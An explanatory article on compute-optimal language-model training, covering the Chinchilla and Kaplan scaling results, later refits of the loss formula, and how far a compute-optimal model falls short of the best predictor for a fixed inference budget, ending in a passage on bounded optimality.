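# Compute-optimal training and the best predictor for a fixed inference budget

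## Two optimisation problems behind one word

Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a machine-learning model and the amount of data it trains on, so that the finished model predicts as accurately as possible. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) popularised the phrase in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models to work out how size and data should grow together, then used the result to build a model named Chinchilla.

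In "compute-optimal", the word "optimal" describes how a training budget was allocated. Finding the best possible predictor for a given amount of computation per prediction is a different problem. A compute-optimal model can perform much worse than the best possible predictor with the same inference budget.

### Loss and its floor

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and the score for the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average of these scores over all tokens is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

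With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, if the model gave it a probability of 1/4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over all of them would lose 10.8 nats per token.

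Perfect prediction is impossible for most text, because what comes before does not settle what comes next. Suppose that half of all writers follow "I really like" with "chocolate" and the other half with "tea". The best a predictor can do is give each word a probability of 1/2, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A predictor that gives "chocolate" 0.9 and "tea" 0.1 loses only 0.11 nats half the time but 2.30 nats the other half, which averages to 1.20. The 0.69 nats are the entropy of the next word given the context. The additional 0.51 nats are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predictor's probabilities lie from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, which holds exactly for any model:

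loss = entropy of the next token given its context + average KL divergence of the model from the true probabilities

Only the second term depends on the model. The Bayes-optimal predictor outputs the true conditional probabilities, however much computation that takes. Its divergence is zero, so its loss equals the entropy, the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls this minimum the "irreducible loss" and any loss above it the "reducible loss".

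The floor is hard to measure. It depends on how much earlier text the predictor receives. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate conditional entropy for each context length, and this entropy falls as the context grows. No one can calculate the floor by counting which tokens follow which contexts, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues instead train models on more and more data and treat each model's loss as an upper bound on the entropy. Other researchers estimate the floor by fitting a constant to the losses of many trained models. With either method, any figure for a real language model's reducible loss depends on an estimate of the entropy.

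### What training costs and what a prediction costs

The two main quantities are N, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D, the number of tokens in its training data. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the rules of thumb that link these quantities. A dense model uses every parameter in every prediction. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes about 2N FLOPs. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. *CWM* (2025), a Meta paper on a code-writing model, explains that this pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass because it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and each layer's inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per token,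 or 6ND for the whole run.

Both rules leave out part of the computation in attention, the operation by which a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) relates each token to the ones before it. That part grows with the length of the context, but omitting it makes little difference over ordinary training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations one by one for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The biggest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. For this much larger run, 6ND gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

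The same model needs about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for each token it predicts. Training compute depends on both N and D, but compute per prediction depends only on N. Halving N and doubling D therefore leaves training compute unchanged and halves the compute per prediction. If N stays fixed, doubling D doubles training compute but adds nothing per prediction. Two models can therefore use the same compute per prediction and have very different losses.

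### The two problems side by side

Hoffmann and colleagues frame compute-optimal training as choosing N and D to minimise the loss L(N, D), subject to FLOPs(N, D) = C, where C is the training budget. The architecture, optimiser, type of data and rest of the training recipe stay fixed. The solution is the compute-optimal model for that recipe and budget.

The problem for the finished predictor has a different constraint and many more candidates. It is to find the program that minimises expected loss within a limit on the FLOPs used for each prediction. The program may be a transformer, another kind of network, a hand-written algorithm or a mixture of these, and the resources needed to find it do not count. The solution is the bounded-optimal predictor, named after the definition of bounded-optimal agents in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Russell (2017) points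 out in *Defining Intelligence* that a solution must exist if the machine is finite, because such a machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must do best.

| | Training problem | Inference problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the budget counts | All FLOPs spent on producing the model, about 6ND | FLOPs for each prediction by the finished model, about 2N per token if it is dense |
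| What one chooses | N and D, within one training recipe | Any program |
| Comparison class for the winner | Other models from the same recipe and training budget | Every program that runs within the same inference budget, however costly to find |
| Name of the winner | Compute-optimal model | Bounded-optimal predictor |

"Finite" has to cover memory as well as speed, because a limit on FLOPs alone would let a program look up answers in an astronomically large list with hardly any arithmetic. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study a close relative of the inference problem, the best probabilistic program under a limit on running time, with an objective that also penalises program length. Usage elsewhere is looser still. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also applies "compute-optimal" to the choice of whether to use the FLOPs available for a question on a larger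 model or on more attempts by a smaller one.

For a compute-optimal model with N parameters, the various standards fall into a fixed order:

loss of the compute-optimal model ≥ loss of the best setting of its N parameters ≥ loss of the bounded-optimal predictor at the same inference cost ≥ loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor

Training can at most find the best setting of the parameters. The model with that setting is a program within the inference budget, so the best predictor for that budget does at least as well, though it cannot do better than the true probabilities.

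The last step in the chain can be large. For example, a document might contain the product of two 300-digit primes followed by the smaller prime. The product determines the smaller prime, so the prime's digits have zero entropy given the product, and the Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss on them. No known method can find those digits within the FLOPs that a language model spends on a token.

Compute-optimal training deliberately stops before a model reaches the lowest loss it is capable of. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed training budget is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended many more tokens for a model of a given size, but they too concluded that training should stop before the model reaches its lowest loss. More training would improve a compute-optimal model without increasing the compute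 needed to run it.

Developers who pay to run their models noticed this early. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), introducing Meta's first *LLaMA* models, objected that the Chinchilla objective "disregards the inference budget". Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but Touvron's team found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. The Llama 3 team also trained its smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal, and reports that they outperform compute-optimal models with the same inference budget. These results show that better predictors exist for the same inference budget, but a comparison among transformers that all learned in much the same way cannot show how much better the best program would be.

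Some arguments about AI agents start from the observation that leading models sit on the scaling frontier, the curve of lowest losses for each training budget, and conclude that these models act nearly as well as anything could with their computing resources. These arguments go from a premise about the training problem to a conclusion about the inference problem, so they need a further reason to think the two optima are close together.

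### An example with eight contexts

The distance between the optima is easy to compute in a simple enough model. The one below adapts a model from *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), in which an algorithm stores every item it meets in a table with the item's label, recalls the label if the item returns, and fails only on new items. An item with probability p is absent from n training samples and then appears in the test with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, and summing these terms over all items gives the expected error. Hutter's table can grow without limit, which separates the effect of data from the effect of model size. The model below caps the number of entries so that size also affects the error.

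Suppose there are eight contexts, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/128. Each context determines the next bit, 0 or 1, so the next bit has no entropy given the context, and the Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss. Losses here are measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

The model is a table with one entry for each of the m most frequent contexts. Each entry starts blank, and the first training sample that contains its context fills it with the correct bit. If a context has a filled entry, the table gives that bit a probability of 1, and the loss is 0. Otherwise, the table gives each of the two possible bits a probability of 1/2, and the loss is 1 bit. Each training sample takes m units of computation, one for each entry to check, so training on D samples takes mD units, the counterpart of 6ND. A prediction takes m units, the counterpart of 2N.

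The training budget is 48 units. A table of four entries can then have D = 12 samples. The four contexts without an entry have a total probability of 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/128 = 0.0625, and each of them costs 1 bit whenever it occurs, so they add 0.0625 bits to the loss. The other contributions come from entries that may still be blank after 12 samples:

- for the context with probability 1/2: 1/2 × (1/2)¹² = 0.0001
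- for 1/4: 1/4 × (3/4)¹² = 0.0079
- for 1/8: 1/8 × (7/8)¹² = 0.0252
- for 1/16: 1/16 × (15/16)¹² = 0.0288

These add up to 0.0620, and the expected loss is 0.1245 bits. The same sum for other sizes gives:

| Entries m | Samples D | Loss from contexts without an entry | Loss from blank entries | Total loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
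| **4** | **12** | **0.063** | **0.062** | **0.125** |
| 6 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.145 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.206 |

Tables with five and seven entries lose 0.147 and 0.206 bits, with D rounded down because five and seven do not divide 48. The compute-optimal choice is m = 4 and D = 12. A two-entry table almost certainly fills both entries but has no entry for a quarter of cases. The eight-entry table has an entry for every case, but there are too few samples to fill them all.

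The two middle columns correspond to the two parts of the reducible loss. The capacity gap is the loss of the best model of a given size minus the Bayes-optimal loss. For four entries it is 0.0625 bits, since a table with all four entries filled still has to guess on the four rarest contexts. The training gap is the loss of the trained model minus the loss of the same model with the best parameter settings, here 0.0620 bits. The compute-optimal table's reducible loss is therefore about twice the minimum for a table of its size. Training on more samples could remove nearly all of the training gap without changing the compute needed for each prediction.

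Hoffmann and colleagues split a language model's loss in the same way, into the entropy of text, a gap due to the transformer's limited size and a gap due to its limited training, and then fitted a formula to the two gaps. In a real model, the training gap arises partly because the data are a finite sample, as in the table, and partly because the optimiser takes too few steps to extract everything the sample contains. Bottou and Bousquet (2007) had already argued in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that in large-scale learning the best trade-off depends on how much computation the optimisation algorithm needs.

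The best use of 48 units leaves much unlearned, mainly in the contexts with probabilities 1/8 and 1/16. This agrees with Hutter's general result that after n samples the error comes mainly from items with a probability of around 1/n. Filling those last entries reliably takes many samples. With 48 samples, the four-entry table's loss falls to 0.066 bits, close to its limit of 0.0625, but training now takes 192 units. A six-entry table trained on 32 samples uses the same 192 units and loses only 0.046 bits. If only training compute matters, the larger table is the better choice, even though some of its entries may not be filled. If the money goes on predictions instead, the smaller, more thoroughly trained table may be better. Training it this way is overtraining, in the sense of using more tokens than the compute-optimal allocation would give a model.

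The larger budget does not bring the winner closer to the best table of its own size, at least in relative terms. The six-entry table, which is compute-optimal at 192 units, has a capacity gap of 0.016 bits and a training gap of 0.030. Its total gap is almost three times its capacity gap, while the total gap of the four-entry winner at 48 units was twice its capacity gap. These ratios depend on the probabilities chosen for the example and can't be used to predict the ratios for language models, whose gaps have to be measured.

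The comparison so far covers only tables that store the most frequent contexts and guess on the rest. The inference problem allows any program, and a better one exists within a budget of four units. One of the two possible bits follows at most four of the eight contexts, so a program can list those contexts and output the other bit for everything else. It makes at most four checks per prediction and is never wrong. The bounded-optimal loss at this inference budget is therefore zero, and the compute-optimal table's entire loss of 0.125 bits is avoidable, including the capacity gap. However, writing the list requires knowing which bit follows each of the eight contexts, and the training budget allows only 12 samples, while a context with probability 1/128 takes 128 samples on average to appear once.

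## What the Chinchilla experiments optimised and the gap their formula leaves

A laboratory usually knows its training budget in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how large a model a laboratory should train with a given budget. The accepted answer at the time, from Kaplan and colleagues, was to make the model about 5.5 times as large and the training data only 1.8 times as large for every tenfold increase in compute. Developers had used their growing budgets mainly to train larger models. By early 2022, the largest dense language models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, and most had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

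Hoffmann's team concluded that these models were much too large for their compute budgets. They found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

### Three estimates of the best allocation

The 400-odd training runs used models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team analysed the runs in three ways. Each analysis gives two power laws, with the best parameter count N growing as Cᵃ and the best token count D growing as Cᵇ, where C is the training budget. Since C is about 6ND, a and b add up to 1.

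In the first method, the team took a fixed set of model sizes and trained each for four different lengths. From the curves of loss against FLOPs, they found the size with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets and fit a power law to those sizes.

For the second method, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving the larger models fewer tokens. At each budget, the final losses form a valley when plotted against model size, because small models lack capacity and large ones run out of compute before they have been trained on enough data. They fitted a parabola to the points to find the size with the lowest loss. For the third method, they fitted a formula for the loss to the final losses of all the runs and used it to calculate the best allocation.

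| Method | a (growth of model size) | b (growth of data) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point of the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula for the loss | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The team then tested the disagreement with Kaplan directly. At 10²¹ FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's first method gives about 2.9 billion. They trained one model close to each size, with the same depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller one reached a lower final loss.

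Chinchilla was the large test, with the same training compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann's methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for this budget, and the team chose 70 billion, with 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also needs a quarter of the compute that Gopher needs per prediction.

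Some of Chinchilla's advantage may come from differences other than its allocation of compute. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser and a more precise copy of the weights during training, and the same changes improved a 680-million-parameter model in a side experiment. Its larger dataset was also more likely to contain passages from the tests. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs is less affected by these differences, and it also favours Chinchilla's allocation.

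Both tests compared Chinchilla with a larger model that had the same training budget. Neither included a 70-billion-parameter model trained for longer, because that would have exceeded the budget.

### Why Kaplan's optimum was different

Hoffmann's team suspected the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all runs, so the learning rate had hardly fallen when they measured the shorter ones.

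This turned out to be a minor cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the set-up one step at a time, using over 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Kaplan's raw measurements had given an exponent of 0.88 for model size, and the published 0.73 included a correction for batch size, the amount of data used in each update. On a web dataset called RefinedWeb, Porian's sequence went as follows:

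| Set-up | a (growth of model size) |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 |
| Also count the compute in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser settings for each model size, without lowering the learning rate | 0.497 |

The warm-up is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's was so long that small models reached their best allocation before it ended, so they needed extra tokens to finish it. With a shorter warm-up and a tuned optimiser, the exponent almost exactly matches Hoffmann's, even though this set-up has no learning-rate decay.

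*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains most of the discrepancy by a different method. It assumes Hoffmann's formula is correct, uses it to generate artificial losses for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and counts their parameters as Kaplan did, without the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). The resulting exponent is close to Kaplan's 0.73. Embeddings hold a large share of a very small model's parameters, so leaving them out distorts the trend.

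The episode shows how much the best allocation depends on the training recipe. Kaplan's warm-up and batch size handicapped small models, and the best allocation for models trained that way really was different. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed Hoffmann's analysis in various ways and found that its guidance held up.

### The three parts of the loss

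Hoffmann's third method is the important one here, because its formula separates the training gap from the capacity gap. An appendix to the paper derives the formula from three predictors. Let f\* be the Bayes-optimal predictor, f_N the transformer with N parameters that has the lowest expected loss, and f_N,D the transformer that one pass over D tokens actually produces. Then:

L(f_N,D) = L(f\*) + [L(f_N) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_N,D) − L(f_N)]

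This holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The first term is the entropy of the text, the first bracket is the capacity gap, and the second bracket is the training gap. The decomposition does not include the bounded-optimal predictor, so it cannot show how much of the capacity gap is avoidable within the same inference budget.

The assumptions come in the next step. Hoffmann's team supposed that the capacity gap depends only on N and the training gap only on D, and that each falls as a power law:

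L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Theory offered rough expectations for the exponents. For two-layer networks the capacity gap should fall about as fast as 1/N^0.5, and a one-pass optimiser can at best reduce the training gap about as fast as 1/D^0.5. The fit to the real runs gave slower declines:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹², the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token. For Gopher, it gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Relative to Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.031 nats per token, and its additional training data lowers it by 0.088.

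These coefficients have a known error. The formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, have about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated by recovering the data from a published figure, where the position and colour of each dot encode a run's size, compute and loss. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these runs and got:

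L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Their fit is much better statistically. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that the original fit was worse because the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the minimum. The early stop also explains why the original paper put its exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the original fit even worse.

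The refit recommends about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's budget, very close to what Hoffmann's team built. The total losses hardly change, but their composition does:

| | Entropy (E) | Capacity gap | Training gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, original fit | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
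| Gopher, refit | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

The refit has a higher floor, and the increase comes almost entirely out of the training gap.

### A constant share of the reducible loss

At the compute-optimal allocation, the formula fixes the ratio between the two gaps. With C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

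−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and substituting D back in gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, a 1% larger model reduces the capacity gap by about α% of its value, and the 1% fewer tokens that pay for it raise the training gap by about β% of its value. At the best allocation these two changes cancel. The training gap is therefore α/β times the capacity gap, and its share of the reducible loss is:

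training gap / reducible loss = α/(α + β)

According to the formula, the training gap makes up the same share of a compute-optimal model's reducible loss at any budget C, whether 10²⁰ or 10²⁶ FLOPs. The share is 0.34/0.62, or 55%, with the original exponents and 0.3478/0.7136, or 49%, with the refitted ones.

Chinchilla's share is 66% under the original fit, because that fit's optimum for the budget is only about 40 billion parameters. Under the refit, the share is 48%, almost exactly what the rule predicts.

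The expression α/(α + β) is also b, the exponent with which the best amount of data grows with compute. Hoffmann's first two methods estimate b without fitting E, A or B, so they provide a check on its value. They give 0.50 and 0.51, and Porian's tuned runs imply 0.50. If the loss is a sum of two power laws, the training gap is therefore about half of the reducible loss.

The parabola method also has a flaw, but it matters little for this purpose. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to noise-free data from Hoffmann's formula and got the wrong optimum, because it fits a symmetric curve to slightly lopsided valleys. If the tested sizes are centred on the true optimum, the error multiplies the recommended size by the same factor at every budget, so it doesn't change the exponents. In practice the centring is imperfect. Czech and colleagues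 estimate that the method overstates the best number of tokens by about 60% when applied to the runs behind Meta's Llama 3.

Kaplan's team had already derived a similar result from their own formula. They calculated that, for any budget, compute-efficient training should stop when the loss is about 10% above the value it would eventually converge to. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of convergence, this reaches the same loss with 65% less training compute. However, the model is 2.7 times as large, so each later prediction takes about 2.7 times the compute.

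The training gap of 0.075 nats is only 4% of Chinchilla's total loss, but about half of its distance from the entropy floor, which the refit puts at 0.157 nats. The distance from the floor is the more meaningful measure because most of the total loss is entropy, which no predictor can remove. Kaplan's team suggest a thought experiment in which we add a string of random tokens to every text. Every model's loss rises by the same amount, and the training gap becomes a smaller percentage of it, although no model has become any better or worse at predicting language. They add that even a small decrease in the distance may bring a significant improvement in quality. A distance of 0.157 nats means that the probability Chinchilla gives to the actual next token is, in geometric average, about 85% of what the Bayes-optimal predictor would give it.

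### The same loss from a smaller model

The training gap can also be expressed as a difference in size. Take a compute-optimal model with N parameters and ask how small a model could be and still reach the same loss, if it had unlimited training data. The smaller model has no training gap, so its capacity gap may be as large as the first model's entire reducible loss, which is (1 + α/β) times the first model's capacity gap. Its size N′ is then given by:

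N′/N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

With the original exponents, the ratio is 2.21^(−2.94), or about 0.097, so a model about a tenth the size would match the loss of the compute-optimal one. With the refit, the ratio is 0.146, or about a seventh. Since compute per prediction is proportional to N, the compute-optimal model uses between seven and ten times as many FLOPs per token as are needed to reach its loss, even if the only alternatives are transformers of the same family.

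Unlimited data do not exist, and the last part of the reduction is extremely expensive. The table shows what it takes for a smaller model to match the compute-optimal one, as multiples of the compute-optimal model's tokens and training FLOPs:

| Size of the smaller model | Tokens, original fit | Training compute, original fit | Tokens, refit | Training compute, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4 × | 1.2 × | 2.5 × | 1.3 × |
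| 1/4 | 12 × | 2.9 × | 18 × | 4.5 × |
| 1/6 | 66 × | 11 × | 710 × | 120 × |

Halving the model's size takes only 20 to 30% more training compute, and a developer who expects to run the model a great deal will soon save that much on inference. Under the refit, a model a sixth of the size would need 710 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 10¹⁵, so no one could train it at Chinchilla's scale. This difference helps explain why, as Czech and colleagues describe, developers deliberately overtrain their small and medium-sized models, while the largest model in a family is still often close to compute-optimal.

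The choice of fit matters more for Chinchilla itself. The original coefficients imply that a model of 2.9 billion parameters trained on unlimited data could match its loss, while the refit implies that 10.7 billion would be needed.

### What happens as budgets grow

Although each gap's share of the reducible loss stays constant, both gaps shrink as compute grows. Along the line of compute-optimal models, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so each tenfold increase in training compute reduces it by 30% with the original exponents and by 34% with the refit. A budget 65 times Chinchilla's, about what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, would cut both gaps roughly in half. If the trend continues indefinitely, the reducible loss goes to zero. Someone who believes that scaled-up models are nearly optimal can therefore fairly reply that a gap making up half of the reducible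 loss will also become very small.

This is correct, but the models in this sequence have different inference budgets. The capacity gap shrinks only if N grows. On the compute-optimal path, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the model about three times as large, which also roughly triples the compute per prediction. As training compute goes to infinity, so does the compute per prediction. The limit of the sequence is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has no bound on its inference compute.

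If the inference budget fixes N, only D can grow. As D grows, the loss approaches E + A/N^α, which is 1.90 nats at Chinchilla's size under the refit. This is the lower limit for a 70-billion-parameter transformer trained with this recipe. Other programs with the same inference budget, about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, may do better.

The formula does at least give a range for the distance to the bounded-optimal predictor, whose loss lies between those of a fully trained 70-billion-parameter transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor. If the refit is right, Chinchilla's loss is between 0.075 and 0.157 nats above the bounded optimum for its inference budget. The original fit gives 0.163 to 0.247. The range narrows in nats as models scale up, but its lower end stays at about half of its upper end. A better predictor could therefore remove at least half of the reducible loss of a compute-optimal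 model of any size (or slightly less, with the refit) without using more compute per prediction.

### How far to trust the numbers

E is the weakest part of the formula. It is the loss the fitted curve approaches as N and D both go to infinity, and no run comes near that limit. The two fits to Chinchilla's data differ by 0.12 nats on E, which is nearly as much as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the refit. Kaplan's team got about 1.7 nats from the point where two of their trends contradict each other, and conjectured that this might estimate the entropy of language. The similarity to the original Chinchilla fit's 1.69 means little, because the text and the tokens were different.

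The fitted intercept also includes any loss that stayed constant across the range of the experiments, even if it doesn't come from true randomness. If some text is predictable in principle but far too hard for any transformer tested, like the prime factors in the earlier example, the fit treats the loss on that text as irreducible. The Bayes-optimal loss is then lower than E, and the true reducible loss is larger than the formula's.

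More recent work questions the form of the equation too. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, point out that a sum of two separate terms makes the benefit of extra parameters independent of the amount of data. They measured the loss surface on a published grid of 404 runs, called Farseer, and found that extra parameters help more when there are more data. Their alternative adds one exponent, k:

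L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On Farseer and on SK-Grid, a grid of 134 runs trained for the study, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the errors on larger models and longer runs were usually much smaller than with the original formula. On Chinchilla's data the best k was 0.77, and accuracy improved little.

The outer exponent k does not move the optimum, because the N and D that minimise the sum in brackets also minimise its k-th power. The condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β still holds, and the training gap is still a constant share of the reducible loss. But that share is now 1 − (β/(α + β))^k, which is smaller when k is below 1. With the published coefficients for the full grids, the share is 22% for Farseer and 21% for SK-Grid. For Chinchilla's data, k = 0.77 would make it about 41% if α and β are roughly equal.

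Part of this drop comes from the floor, E, which is 1.14 on SK-Grid under the coupled formula and 1.75 under Hoffmann's additive one, so the coupled formula counts much more of the loss as reducible. For a model with a billion parameters and 34 billion tokens, the coupled fit gives a training gap of about 0.30 nats out of 1.42 nats of reducible loss, and the additive fit gives 0.39 out of 0.82. The shares differ by more than a factor of two, but the gaps are fairly close. Videau and colleagues warn that they cannot determine the floor from their data, because k and E can compensate for each other and no run is large enough for the loss to level off.

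The size calculation is less sensitive to the new exponent, because k cancels out of the formula for N′/N. What remains are differences in α and β:

| Fit | Training gap as a share of reducible loss | Size of a fully trained model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 55% | 1/10 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 49% | 1/7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with five outlying runs included | 43% | 1/5 |
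| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 22% | between 1/6 and 1/7 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 21% | 1/3 |

The coupled fits also imply that the reducible loss falls more slowly, by 15 to 21% for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 30%.

Treating any one row as the answer would be a mistake. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's, and searched for all the versions of Hoffmann's formula that match the data at least as well as the one the standard fitting procedure produces. When they extrapolated these versions to 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146. The training gap has the same problem even at ordinary budgets, because it is defined using a model trained on unlimited data, which is itself an extrapolation.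 Hoffmann's team also noticed that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high budgets than a power law would predict. If so, the exponents are not quite constant, and the share may not be either.

The formula is also limited by the range of models used to fit it. Porian and colleagues note that L(N, D) should ideally be the loss of the best architecture of size N, trained by the best method that uses D tokens. In practice, experimenters train one configuration for each pair of values, chosen with the help of earlier tuning. A better architecture or optimiser would change the coefficients, and the refits above show how much they can vary with different data and training recipes.

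The term A/N^α may overstate the capacity gap. That gap depends on f_N, the best possible setting of the N parameters, whereas the fitted term describes the loss that one training recipe would approach with ever more data. Gradient descent may settle somewhere worse than f_N however long it runs, and no one has an independent way to find f_N for a large transformer. If the recipe does fall short, the formula attributes to model size some loss that comes from training, and B/D^β understates the training gap. Longer runs with the same recipe would not reveal this, but a different way of training a model of the same size could.

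## The theory of the best predictor for a limited inference budget

The fitted formulas compare transformers with other transformers, so they can only give a range for how far a transformer is from the best program of any kind. Russell and Subramanian proposed finding the best program for a given machine as a goal for artificial intelligence in 1995, because no real machine could reach the field's usual goal, perfect rationality.

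### From the best action to the best program

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Working out that action takes time, so no such agent exists except in trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started thinking, however long that takes. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move. A metalevel rational agent accounts for the time spent thinking and chooses the best combination of computations and final action for each decision. However, choosing those computations is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem.

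Bounded optimality applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. A designer chooses a program for a given machine, and the time the program spends computing, or choosing what to compute, affects how well it performs.

In the formal version, an agent function f maps every possible history of observations to an action. Its value V(f, E) is the expected utility of what happens when the agent acts this way in the environments E. The perfectly rational agent has the best of all functions:

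f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E)

A machine M can run a finite set of programs, L_M. Running program l on M produces one particular agent function, Agent(l, M). The bounded-optimal program is the best of those that the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E)

A correct output is useful only if the program produces it in time. Russell and Subramanian point out that a chess program which searches every line to the end of the game picks a perfect move in each position but loses on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and the bounded-optimal chess program is the one with the best expected results under tournament rules.

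### An agent with an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian constructed an optimal agent for a simple class of machines and proved that it was optimal. Their agents run a sequence of decision rules, each with a fixed running time and quality. When a deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best answer it has so far.

One example has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The third rule has a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second has a 50% chance of finishing, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the first and then the second gives quality 0.2 between seconds 2 and 7 and quality 0.5 after that, so its expected quality is also 0.25. No sequence does better, so the most accurate rule contributes nothing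 to the best program. On a machine four times as fast, the third rule finishes in 1.75 seconds, and running it alone gives the highest possible expected quality, 0.58.

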